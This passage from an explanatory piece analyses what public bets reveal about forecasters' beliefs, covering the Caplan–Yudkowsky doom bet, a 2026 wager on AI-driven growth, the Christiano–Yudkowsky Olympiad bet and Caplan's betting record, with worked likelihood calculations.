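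In *Some points on betting*, Dourado says that everyone in the argument accepted Smith's point about single bets. They still disagreed about how often it matters, and Caplan seems closer to the truth on that. Few people set up offsetting bets for a blog post. Hedges against a job or a large investment are more common, but a judge can often find out about those.

### Bets on catastrophe

Even a sincere, careful bettor's odds will mislead if the event being bet on would make money worth less to the bettor. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a political expert who expects a certain candidate to win and thinks the victory would ruin her country. She would be so unhappy if he won that no payment would matter to her, so she won't bet on him at any odds. An outsider who judged by her bets would conclude that she expects him to lose.

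A small change to the break-even calculation captures this. Let p be the probability of the event, and let v be what a dollar is worth to the bettor if the event happens, as a fraction of what it is worth otherwise. With probability p the bettor gains winnings worth only v times their face value, and with probability 1 − p the bettor loses the stake in full. The bet is worth taking only if

p × v × winnings > (1 − p) × stake

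which means that p must exceed stake / (stake + v × winnings). For an even-money bet with v = 1, the threshold is the usual 50%. If v is 0.1 it rises to 91%, and if v is zero no probability is high enough. People who expected powerful AI soon made this objection in 2022, when Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against them on AI test scores.

The same adjustment makes betting against disaster more attractive. An optimist who loses owes money only in a world where it hardly matters, and there may be no one left to collect it. If v is 0.1, someone who gives the disaster an 80% chance should still take the optimist's side of a $100 bet at even odds, because a 20% chance of winning $100 is worth more than an 80% chance of losing what feels like $10. A judge can therefore learn little about what either group believed from the fact that pessimists refused to bet and optimists were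 eager to.

In 2012 the economist Garett Jones suggested a way round this, which the LessWrong post *Betting on bad futures* summarises. The optimist pays the pessimist immediately, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum if the world still exists on the agreed date.

### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bet of this kind in January 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront. If AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation.

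To find the break-even probability, suppose that safe investments earn 2% a year above inflation. Over 13 years $100 would grow to about $129, so a debt of $200 in 2030 is equivalent to about $155 in 2017. Yudkowsky received $100 in 2017 and has to pay the $200 only if doom has not happened by 2030. If p is the probability of doom by then, he breaks even when (1 − p) × 155 = 100, which makes p about 35%. If both men cared only about the money, Yudkowsky thought the probability was above 35% and Caplan thought it was below.

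That figure depends heavily on the interest rate. Caplan, in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, calls the wager primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years. Someone who would otherwise have to borrow at 5.5% above inflation should accept Caplan's $100 even if he thinks AI is harmless.

In 2026 Caplan made a similar bet with Greg Colbourn, paying him $250 in return for a promise of $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. Caplan points out that the shorter term makes this a much better deal for him. It is also costlier for a pessimist. The table gives the chance of doom at which each pessimist breaks even, assuming a four-year term for Colbourn.

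| Real interest rate | Yudkowsky, 13 years | Colbourn, about 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

Colbourn's acceptance is therefore somewhat stronger evidence of pessimism than Yudkowsky's, though neither sum is large enough to prove much.

The bet's written terms make it even harder to infer beliefs from the odds. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, so an AI disaster that killed 99% of people would count as a win for him. He also wins if someone in control of an AI deliberately uses it to end the world. Yudkowsky's broader warning has no date, so if the world survives until 2030, he will lose the bet, but that won't show he was wrong about what AI will eventually do.

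Yudkowsky also had an unusual reason for betting. He was impressed that Caplan had never lost a public bet, and he required the announcement to mention that he was "trying to exploit Bryan's amazing bet-winning abilities" to save the world. This is presumably a joke, but if he was willing to pay a small sum for it, the odds he accepted don't reveal his probability of doom. A judge should rely on what Yudkowsky has written about AI and treat the bet as weak support for his sincerity.

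Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, argues that if people expected AI to kill everyone, they would borrow heavily and enjoy their last years. He has never met anyone with this belief who claimed to be doing so. His argument has some force against a person who is nearly certain of doom within a few years. But someone who puts the chance at 50% has an even chance of living to face the debts, which is a good reason to avoid ruinous ones. Caplan's reply to Smith and Cowen also weakens his argument. If most people manage their money out of habit, separately from their opinions, their failure to borrow is weak evidence of what they believe.

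Paying first also requires the optimist to trust the pessimist to repay. The pessimist benefits only by spending the money before the end, and the optimist wants to be sure of getting it back. If Yudkowsky had to lock away $200 as a guarantee, he would have less to spend than before he made the bet. Such bets therefore work best for small sums or between people who trust each other, and a small bet is weak evidence of what the bettor believes.

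### The 2026 wager on explosive growth

A much larger bet began with a proposal on X in August 2026. It is about whether inflation-adjusted US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. Growth is now about 2% a year. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms as three separate bets.

| Bets on fast growth | Stake | Bets against | Stake |
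|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | Total | $240,000 |

The break-even probability is 60/300, or 20%.

Most of the settlement rules deal with ways in which the official figures could mislead:

- Growth counts only from the previous peak, meaning the highest quarterly figure recorded up to a year earlier. If output per person fell from 100 to 88 in a recession and recovered to 102 a year later, it would have grown by 16%, but it would be only 2% above the peak.
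- Only humans count as people, even if the official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.
- The fast-growth side wins as soon as the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes a qualifying quarter. If none has appeared by the first estimate for the end of 2033, the other side wins.
- If a figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the bureau's third estimate. Later revisions don't reopen the bet.
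- Payments rise with consumer prices. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks.

Nobody has to deposit money, which removes the cost of locking up a stake for seven years, but the winners have to trust the losers to pay. If MacAskill thought there was a 75% chance that Moll would pay, his break-even probability would rise from 20% to 25%.

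Moll's bet puts only a loose bound on his belief, since it implies only that he gives explosive growth less than a 20% chance. Three weeks later, Moll and Imas (2026) wrote in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that growth above even 10% was "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4–5% was a more reasonable baseline. If "extremely unlikely" means 3%, Moll's expected gain is $8,500 on a bet in which he risks $40,000. The two economists expect AI itself to advance very fast, but they doubt that the whole economy could automate quickly enough, or that people would keep spending heavily on whatever AI had made cheap.

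Adjusting for inflation doesn't remove the problem of v, because people may be so rich in a boom that an extra dollar matters less to them. If everyone involved would value money half as much in that case, the dividing line moves from 20% to 33% for both sides. MacAskill would need to be more confident than the odds suggest, and Moll could be less so. (Since MacAskill's winnings would go to charity, his v depends on how much good the money could still do by then.)

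In 2023, Caplan and Barnett bet on whether world output will exceed its previous peak by 30% in any year before 2043. Caplan explains in *Explosive Growth Bet* that they set the stakes as amounts of the S&P 500 share index, $2,000 worth against $500, because $2,000 in cash would be trivial if Barnett were right. He also appears to make a mistake in the post, asking how world output could "more than double in a year" when Barnett needs only a 30% rise. If Caplan misread the terms, his acceptance is better evidence of what he thinks about a doubling than about a 30% rise.

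In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, Tabarrok said of the 2026 wager that he didn't think either side was bluffing, and that he would side with Moll. The size of the bet supports his view that both sides are sincere, since few people would pay $25,000 just to make a point.

Second-hand accounts of the wager already differ. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), relaying a summary by the economist Arnold Kling, reports that Moll is risking $80,000 against $20,000. It also adds Dwarkesh Patel and Robin Hanson to the two sides, though neither is named in the August terms. The bet may have grown since August, or the summary may be mistaken, so a judge should use the August figures until the parties publish new ones.

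### What a refused bet shows

In *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* (Econlib, 2021), Caplan writes that people who refuse to bet at all know deep down that they don't know what they are talking about. Elsewhere he calls a normal person who won't bet on his own claims "shifty as a weasel".

In December 2024, the economist Scott Sumner explained on Econlib why he hadn't bet on his own forecast for that year's presidential election. He had publicly given Donald Trump, who went on to win, a 75% chance when betting markets gave him 60–65%. At a market price of 62.5%, a $100 bet would have earned Sumner $20 on average by his estimate, which he didn't think worth the trouble of opening an account. A large bet would have put his wife's money at risk as well as his own. Betting with strangers would have meant chasing them for payment, and accepting one challenge would have invited many more from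 hostile readers. Nothing suggests that his 75% forecast was insincere.

How much we learn from a refusal depends on how often sincere people refuse. Suppose that 70% of sincere pundits and 90% of insincere ones would turn down a stranger's offer of a $100 bet. A refusal then favours insincerity by only 9 to 7 (about a third of a bit), while an acceptance favours sincerity by 3 to 1 (1.6 bits). These figures are invented, but whenever most people refuse, an acceptance is more informative than a refusal. We also can't simply add up the evidence from repeated refusals, because someone who dislikes betting as much as Sumner does will refuse the tenth offer for the same reasons as the first.

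Cowen sets a more demanding test than a bet when he asks why Caplan, if he has such foresight, isn't rich from trading shares. Caplan answers that share prices may already reflect his view. Someone who correctly predicts that unemployment will fall can't profit from shares if their prices already reflect the fall, but he can still win money from a person who disagrees. A forecaster's failure to trade is therefore weaker evidence than a refusal to bet directly on the claim.

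Some refusals to bet are evidence that a person is less sure than they claim. One of Gelman's readers offers to stake $10 against their $100 whenever someone calls something certain, and finds that most people then want odds much closer to even. Anyone who is certain should accept the bet, since they would break even at 91% confidence. A refusal is stronger evidence if the person often bets on other subjects or has boasted of being ready to bet on this one.

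When someone refuses a bet, the best response is to ask what terms they would accept. Someone who objects to the stake can name another, and someone who fears a better-informed opponent can state a probability without betting. If a forecaster keeps making a confident claim but rejects every version of the bet and won't give a probability, the judge has good reason to discount the confidence, though not necessarily the claim. The same questions apply to people who publicly doubted global warming and then declined to bet on it.

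A forecaster may also refuse a bet because they dispute what it would measure. Julian Simon turned down Paul Ehrlich's second bet for this reason, though he might have agreed with Ehrlich about which way many of the trends would move. The judge should record such an offer with the forecaster's reason and any counter-offer, and shouldn't score it as a lost bet.

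## Weighing one bet between two forecasters

When Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, they stated their probabilities, so a judge doesn't have to infer them from odds. The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, and about 8% of contestants win gold medals. The terms of the bet mention no money. The winner would gain credibility at the loser's expense, and Christiano calculated beforehand how much.

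### The 2021 exchange and the 2022 terms

The bet grew out of an argument about how suddenly AI would change the world. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky expected sharper jumps that nobody could predict from a trend. In November 2021 they looked for events in the next few years to which they assigned clearly different probabilities, and found few. Yudkowsky thought, for example, that Christiano's view made it more likely that the world economy would double over some four-year period before AI ended the world, but he could hardly have won a bet on that before 2045.

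Yudkowsky also said he would not be at all surprised if an AI won Olympiad gold in 2024. Christiano's first reaction was to give this about a 1% chance, and he soon put gold by the end of 2025 at under 4%. Metaculus forecasters were giving about 8% to a stricter version, which also required the developers to make their AI public before the contest. Yudkowsky doubled that figure to "at least 16%" and said he would have to look into the subject before saying how much higher to go.

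Christiano, who had been at the 2008 Olympiad, then read the exam papers from the previous ten years. He could imagine a very impressive theorem-proving program winning gold on two of them. Four more looked tough but possible, and the other four out of reach. He had underestimated how often contestants could win gold by solving only four problems, so he doubled his probability to 8%.

The following February, Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI had to reach the gold standard in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the contestants' time limits, and its developers had to build it before the contest it attempted. Christiano put the chance at under 8% and Yudkowsky put it at over 16%. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure, which would have gained Yudkowsky more credit if an AI won gold and lost him more if none did. Christiano then emailed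 Yudkowsky and treated the prediction as exactly 16%.

Christiano gave a separate 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years. He considered gold a noisy test because a machine can use brute calculation to solve some problems that require insight from a teenager. A program might win gold in a lucky year and still be unable to solve problems that require invention. His rule counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging). In those cases, problem 3 counted as the hardest. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this event, so it can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio between the two men.

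### What each result was worth

| Result | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Likelihood ratio | Credit | Weights if equal before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 8% | 16% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky | 1 bit | Yudkowsky 67%, Christiano 33% |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano | 0.13 bits | Christiano 52%, Yudkowsky 48% |

The credits are log₂(16/8) and log₂(92/84). They are so unequal because both men thought gold unlikely. Even Yudkowsky put the odds at five to one against an AI winning it, so four years without a gold medal would have surprised neither of them.

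On average, a judge learns very little from a bet like this. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, he had a 16% chance of gaining one bit and an 84% chance of losing 0.13 bits, for an average gain of 0.05 bits. If the two men had found an event to which one gave 75% and the other 25%, either result would have favored one of them by 1.6 bits, and the better forecaster would have gained 0.8 bits on average, sixteen times as much. Yudkowsky said he expected great difficulty finding such an event within five years.

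Suppose a judge starts out thinking that Christiano is 100 times as likely as Yudkowsky to have the better view of AI. A one-bit win for Yudkowsky would reduce these odds to 50 to 1. He would need seven independent one-bit wins to draw ahead. After six, the judge would still favour Christiano by 100 to 64, and after seven, the judge would favour Yudkowsky by 128 to 100.

Those wins would come slowly, because at an average gain of 0.05 bits per bet, Yudkowsky would need about 130 such bets and would win about 21 of them. If he won seven out of seven, the judge should suspect his probabilities too. Seven events that each had a true chance of 16% would all happen only about once in 370,000 tries, so he would have been far too cautious.

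The one bit also measures Yudkowsky's advantage over Christiano alone. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (forecasters with outstanding results in earlier contests) gave the gold-medal result a 2.3% chance and specialists gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The comparison is rough because the tournament had its own question and rules, but Christiano's probability was close to the specialists' and Yudkowsky's was about twice theirs. Yudkowsky beats the superforecasters by 2.8 bits, and Christiano, who lost the bet, beats them by 1.8.

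A reader who commented under Christiano's post gave a better forecast than any of them, 30%. When asked why, the reader offered only an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. This forecast beats Yudkowsky's by 0.9 bits, nearly the margin by which Yudkowsky's beats Christiano's, yet few judges would conclude that the reader understands AI better than either man.

### Whether a few hours' thought can test a theory

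Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* at first advised readers who had given the two men equal weight to give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after a gold medal, or Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's if there was none. One reader objected that these factors were far too large, since neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question, and proposed 1.05 and 1.005 instead. With a factor of 1.05, Yudkowsky would need 95 wins, rather than seven, to earn equal weight from someone who had given Christiano 100 times his weight.

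Christiano replied that his numbers came from a standard way of weighting forecasters, which he still endorsed in general. But he agreed that the bet compared a few hours of his own thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while readers wanted to know whose model of AI was right. He added that the bet's result would overlap with other evidence about the two of them. He moved the advice to a footnote because he basically agreed that it was "unreasonable as a prescription".

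How the two men reached their figures supports the objection. Yudkowsky had doubled a number from Metaculus, and Christiano had doubled his own number after reading old exam papers, without any news about AI. If Christiano had stayed at 4%, he would have lost two bits instead of one, so reading the papers affected the score as much as his disagreement with Yudkowsky did.

Suppose that whichever man understands AI better has a 60% chance of also having the better Olympiad figure. If that man is Yudkowsky, the chance of gold is 0.6 × 16% + 0.4 × 8%, or 12.8%. If it is Christiano, the chance is 11.2%. The likelihood ratio is then 1.14, so after allowing for the objection, a gold medal provides about a fifth of a bit of evidence that Yudkowsky understands AI better. It would provide the full bit only if the 60% were 100%. The reader's factor of 1.05 corresponds to about 54%, which is barely better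 than chance.

A figure between 55% and 70% seems reasonable, because the question drew on the two men's general views about how abruptly AI gains new abilities. The win is then worth between a tenth and four-tenths of a bit as evidence about whose view of AI is better, though it is still worth the full bit as a score for the two forecasts.

Christiano later gave another reason for caution: Yudkowsky had picked the question on which they disagreed most. When two people compare their opinions on many subjects and bet on the one where they differ most, one of them is likely to have misjudged that subject. Losing such a bet is therefore weaker evidence of a forecaster's usual judgement than losing on a randomly chosen question.

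### The July 2025 results and the settlement

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted detailed rules for conceding. They appear in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on Manifold, where people trade on forecasts with play money. The AI had to solve enough problems in 4.5 hours a day, with no partial credit. It could draft many proofs of a problem but submit only one. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

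He also tried to clear up an ambiguity. In 2021 Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", but the 2022 terms required an AI built before the contest. Christiano said he would have given about 10% to a version in which an AI could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. If Yudkowsky's 16% applies to this looser version, the ratio is 16 to 10 and his win is worth 0.68 bits. The ambiguity could change the score by a third of a bit.

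The market stood at 45% shortly before the contest. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the gold threshold. According to the announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked under the contestants' time limits without tools or internet access, and three former medallists graded its proofs. Two days later, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported the same score for a Google DeepMind model.

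Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered the Olympiad. Its coordinators graded Google's solutions by the criteria they use for students, so the bet didn't depend on OpenAI's word. They confirmed the answers but did not examine the system that produced them.

The mathematician Terence Tao urged caution about all such results. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, quotes his analogy of a team leader who gives students extra days, rewrites the questions for them, submits only the best of six solutions, or quietly withdraws a team that does badly. Any of these would raise the reported scores. Christiano's rules covered several of them, and he had promised to give developers the benefit of the doubt if they made their attempt within a week. He confirmed the result, and the market resolved yes.

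Neither model solved problem 6, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule because it was a combinatorics problem. Google DeepMind's systems had solved problem 6 of the 2024 Olympiad, but that was an algebra problem. Under the rule, the hardest that year was problem 3, a combinatorics problem they failed to solve. They also spent days on the exam. So the event Christiano gave a 4% chance never happened.

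For this reason Mowshowitz describes the outcome as "not super clear cut". But Christiano had given a separate probability for gold, and on gold he plainly lost. The judge should record two results for him, a one-bit loss on gold and a correct forecast on the hardest problem, where nobody had offered a competing number.

### An unusually easy set of problems

The research group Epoch AI had warned in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that a result could make headlines without being informative, because an AI system had already solved four of the six problems in 2024. Its later analysis, *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), argues that this happened. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, which run from 5 (easy) to 50 ("brutal").

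An Olympiad paper usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. In 2025 the first five problems had difficulty ratings of 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth had 50. Only one other paper since 2000 had five problems at 25 or below, and only two other problems reached 50.

AI systems had already solved harder problems than the first five. In May 2025 Google's Deep Think solved one rated 30 from the US national contest, and in 2024 its AlphaProof system solved one rated 40. Epoch AI found that the five could mostly be solved by doing the obvious thing. The sixth required invention, and no system found the right answer, let alone a proof. Epoch AI does credit the new models with being more reliable, because they produced five proofs without a logical gap and had only one submission per problem.

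Mowshowitz was more impressed by the method. In 2024, experts had to translate the problems into a formal language for specialised systems, which then computed for two to three days. In 2025, general-purpose language models read the problems as written and finished within the time limit. The score alone doesn't show this big change.

The ratings explain how someone can clearly win this bet even though the result reveals little about AI's ability. A system that could solve problems rated up to 25 would have scored 35 points on the 2025 paper, and so would one that could solve problems rated up to 45. The two systems would have scored differently on an ordinary paper, with one problem rated 35 and another rated 40. The bet was only about whether an AI had reached 35 points, and the 2025 paper settled that beyond reasonable dispute.

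Epoch AI was asking how much AI had improved in the months before July 2025, but judging the two forecasts means looking at the period since 2022, when most forecasters thought an Olympiad gold was remote. There could be little news in those last few months and still a great deal of progress since 2022, so the analysis doesn't take away Yudkowsky's credit for his forecast.

The easy exam paper may reduce the likelihood ratio somewhat, because luck with the problems explains part of the result. As an invented example, suppose that if someone had described the 2025 paper to both men in 2022, Christiano would have raised his probability of gold to 25% and Yudkowsky his to 35%. The ratio would then fall to 1.4, or about half a bit of evidence. The effect could be smaller, since an easy paper also raises the score needed for gold. In 2025, either company would have missed gold with one badly flawed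 proof.

Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem would also have failed if the bet had run for one more year. In July 2026, models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the RedNote app, scored full marks at that year's Olympiad (The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*; Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

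### What Christiano said would change his mind

In his 2022 post, Christiano also said how a gold medal would change his views on two larger questions. The first was whether transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive by 2040. The second was whether there would be a hard takeoff, a sudden leap of the kind Yudkowsky expected. The first two columns of figures are Christiano's, and the other two follow from them.

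| Claim | Before | After gold | Likelihood ratio implied | After no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 2 | 24% |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 2.3 | 28% |

The last column is calculated from the rule that a person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Christiano gave a gold medal an 8% chance, so 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × x must equal 25%, which makes x about 24%. Four years without a gold medal should therefore have lowered his probability of early AI only slightly, from 25% to about 24%.

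The move from 30% to 50% on a hard takeoff is surprisingly large, because Christiano says in the same post that the bet has little bearing on deep facts about intelligence or on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had invested in theorem proving. The move implies that a gold medal is slightly stronger evidence for a hard takeoff than for Yudkowsky's skill as a forecaster. Christiano reasoned that a win would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit AI progress more than the steady growth of models does.

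He added that he would make somewhat smaller changes if an AI won gold in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problem. That is what happened, so under his plan, his figure should be between 25% and 40% for 2040 and between 30% and 50% for a hard takeoff.

Before the 2025 contest he wrote in the Manifold market's comments that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He also described his early mistake about the Olympiad as the familiar one of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are, and said it was "not really about AI forecasting". He conceded the bet, but he gave no new figures for 2040 or for takeoff in those comments. Some of the change he had promised was probably due before July 2025, because the silver-medal score of 2024 had already made gold much more likely.

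Other people disagreed about whether the result should change anyone's mind. Commenting on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Cole Wyeth wrote that the headline result "was obviously going to happen" and should not change the views of anyone who had been paying attention. Garrett Baker answered that expecting a gold medal eventually is different from expecting it that month from that company. Baker had been fairly sure that Google DeepMind would be first. The market price supports Baker, since traders who had followed the subject closely still thought gold slightly less likely than not. Wyeth later conceded that the result might justify a small change in views.

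Mowshowitz observed that many people had by then gone far beyond Christiano's 40% for 2040, giving 40% to dates like 2029. He did not attribute this to the Olympiad, and those people had plenty of other evidence. In 2026, one forecaster almost doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%, and explained his reasons in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Measured as a likelihood ratio, this is a slightly bigger change than Christiano had promised for 2040. But the forecaster's evidence included AI's success at very large programming tasks, which are much closer to AI research than Olympiad problems are.

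## Weighing a long run of wins

The Olympiad bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky provided at most one bit of evidence. Bryan Caplan, the economist who wrote the Bettor's Oath, thinks a long series of bets provides far more. He likens one bet to a tennis match, which the weaker player sometimes wins, and a betting record to a tennis ranking. When he had won 14 bets out of 14, he wrote that people who keep winning against any challenger "do so by skill, not luck". Caplan (2020) quoted the passage when his record reached 20 out of 20.

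His streak is probably the best known in public betting. It stood at 9 wins in April 2016, 20 on New Year's Day 2020 and 21 that August. Andrew Gelman later put it at 23 wins in 23 bets in *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, the last exact count in wide circulation. In March 2024 Metaculus still described the streak as unbroken, "for now". More of his bets have come due since then, so the count may have grown or the streak may have ended.

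### What Caplan bets on

An inventory that Econlib published in April 2016 gives the terms of 22 bets. Many of Caplan's opponents expected an upheaval. One thought US inflation might reach 10%, another that riots and terrorism would kill 500 people in France within ten years, and another that a large country would leave the European Union. Caplan bet that none of this would happen. About fifteen of the 22 bets were at even odds, usually for between $20 and $200. (The inventory dates two of them to December 2016, months after it appeared. A reader offered $100 to $1 that this was a mistake.)

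The remaining bets had very uneven odds, as these five show.

| Caplan's side | He risks | He can win | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ron Paul will not be the next US president (2007) | $200 | $1 | 99.5% |
| US inflation will not exceed 5% by the end of 2015 (2013) | $100 | $3 | 97% |
| India's fertility rate will be below 2.0 in 2032–33 (2012) | $100 | $200 | 33% |
| The world will warm by no more than 0.05°C between two 15-year periods (2014) | $333 | $1,000 | 25% |
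| US unemployment will fall below 5% by September 2033 (2013) | $1 | $10 | 9% |

Caplan won the first, second and fifth of these, and each counts as one win in his tally. Tyler Cowen offered extremely generous odds on unemployment and lost in less than three years.

Anyone can lengthen a winning streak by accepting poor odds. If Ron Paul had a 1% chance of becoming president, Caplan lost about a dollar on average by risking $200 to win $1. For this reason, a reader called Phil objected that gamblers and investors measure success by return on capital. By that measure, Caplan's first nine wins earned him $454 on $741 staked. That total assumes that one person accepted his offer to bet on the repayment of the 2008 bank bailout, and Phil asked whether anybody had. Another reader, Kevin Dick, replied that Caplan bets to expose overconfident people, and that a count of wins suits that purpose.

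In *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, Caplan attributes his success to two habits. First, he starts from long-run averages and treats the latest news as a distraction. Before betting with Cowen, he looked at US unemployment figures back to 1948 and assumed that the future would resemble them. Second, he looks out for hyperbole. When the columnist John Podhoretz wrote that a nuclear deal effectively ensured that Iran would have nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles within ten years, Caplan tried unsuccessfully to get him to bet on it.

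Caplan's 2008 bet on petrol shows the first habit. Prices were very high, and he bet that ten years later a gallon would cost $3 or less in 2008 dollars. An Econlib reader recalls Caplan's reasoning that petrol prices rise slowly over the long run, with occasional spikes that fade within a couple of years, and that this looked like another spike.

Someone had suggested a simpler explanation, that Caplan almost always takes the side a betting market would favor. Caplan called this circular, since it doesn't explain how he guesses the market's view when no market exists. That's a fair point about his method, but whether a market would have agreed with him still matters a great deal in judging how much his wins prove.

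### What to compare the streak with

Suppose Caplan is skilled enough to win 95% of the bets he accepts. He would then win 20 in a row 36% of the time, since 0.95²⁰ is 0.36. The likelihood ratio depends on how often someone without his skill would have won the same bets.

| Comparison | Chance of winning all 20 | Likelihood ratio for Caplan | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 50%, like a coin-flipper | about 1 in a million | 376,000 to 1 | 18.5 bits |
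| Wins 80% | 1.2% | 31 to 1 | 5.0 bits |
| Wins 90% | 12% | 2.9 to 1 | 1.6 bits |

Caplan's assumed 95% win rate affects the ratio much less than the choice of bettor we compare him with. Raising his win rate to 100% increases the ratio against the 80% bettor only from 31 to 87, while replacing the coin-flipper with the 80% bettor cuts the ratio by a factor of about 12,000.

The 80% comes from the economist Scott Sumner. He went through Caplan's list on Econlib in January 2020 and found that he would mostly have taken the same side. He thought he would have won about 16 of the 20 bets, and almost certainly not all of them. He called the record "truly extraordinary", partly because he considered some of the bets hard. Caplan might have lost on petrol if fracking had not increased the supply of oil, and on the 2016 election if a few more people in the Midwest had voted for Hillary Clinton.

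Sumner is a much better comparison than a coin, because he is the sort of person a judge could have asked instead of Caplan. But he made the estimate after he knew the results, and people who know how something turned out tend to think they would have seen it coming. He also shares many of Caplan's views on inflation and recessions, so an economist of another school might have won fewer bets. An estimate made in advance could well have been 70% or 75%, which would make the ratio higher than 31.

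Bets that average an 80% chance of winning can also differ widely in their individual chances. If an outsider had a 98% chance of winning each of ten bets and a 62% chance of winning each of the other ten, they would still expect to win 16 but would win all 20 only 0.7% of the time. A judge therefore needs a probability for each bet, because a single win rate for the whole list is only a first approximation.

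The first approximation is still useful. If a judge began with a 10% chance that Caplan was a bettor who wins 95% of the time and a 90% chance that he was one who wins 80% of the time, the streak would raise the 10% to about 78%. The 23 wins Gelman reports would make the likelihood ratio 52 to 1. This is strong evidence, but much weaker than the comparison with a coin suggests.

Caplan was more emphatic after his 21st win. He wrote on Econlib that a consistent record is "almost all signal", and asked what could confirm superior judgement if 21 wins on an immense variety of topics did not. The 21st win came from a 2017 bet of $100 against $50 that Elizabeth Warren would not win the 2020 presidential election. Any single politician is very unlikely to win an election more than three years away, so nearly everyone who made such a bet would have won. A few wins on questions where informed people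 expected him to lose would be better evidence of his judgement than many wins like this one.

The weight of a winning streak also depends on how many other people could have produced one. Sumner points out that among tens of millions of American investors, a few dozen may beat the market for 20 years running by luck. Very few public intellectuals have 20 published bets, however, so he thinks this kind of luck explains little of Caplan's record. He is right if the alternative is coin-flipping, but his case is weaker if the alternative is someone with an 80% chance of winning each bet. If twenty such people each published 20 bets, there would be a 21% chance that at least one of them won every time, and we would hear about that person rather than the others.

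### Which bets reach the list

Bettors look for bets they can win, so Caplan's bets aren't a fair sample of the questions he might have bet on, as the calculations so far have assumed they are.

One of Gelman's readers wasn't aware of Caplan ever saying how many bets he has turned down. His perfect record suggests that he turns down many, or at least doesn't seek them out. At even odds, a bet with a 70% chance of winning is excellent value, but someone who took 20 of them would expect to lose six. Phil compared Caplan to a basketball player whose shooting percentage is too high because he passes up shots worth taking. One reader of Bet On It asked Caplan whether he would accept a bet he thought was 80–20.

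Caplan's opponents aren't a fair sample of the people who disagree with him either. The commentator Richard Hanania wrote under Sumner's post that winning at even odds is less impressive if you search online for the predictions that seem dumbest. Sumner himself, in a later post on Econlib, said that many of the bets were lopsided and that winning them was often like "stealing candy from a baby". Negotiation also skews the terms, and another of Sumner's readers observed that a pundit's prediction becomes more modest once he has to put it in writing. Caplan's opponent in the European Union bet had expected the Union to collapse very soon, but the bet required only that one large country leave by 2020. Caplan won even though this made the bet easier for his opponent.

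Small stakes help explain why anyone accepts such bets. One of Gelman's readers compared Caplan to a poker player who has three aces showing and bets a quarter to keep the others from folding. His opponents can lose $20 or $100 without noticing. A trader commenting on Sumner's post said large, liquid markets would be a better test, because an overconfident person there has to compete with people who have a lot of money at risk. Sumner agreed that success there would be more impressive.

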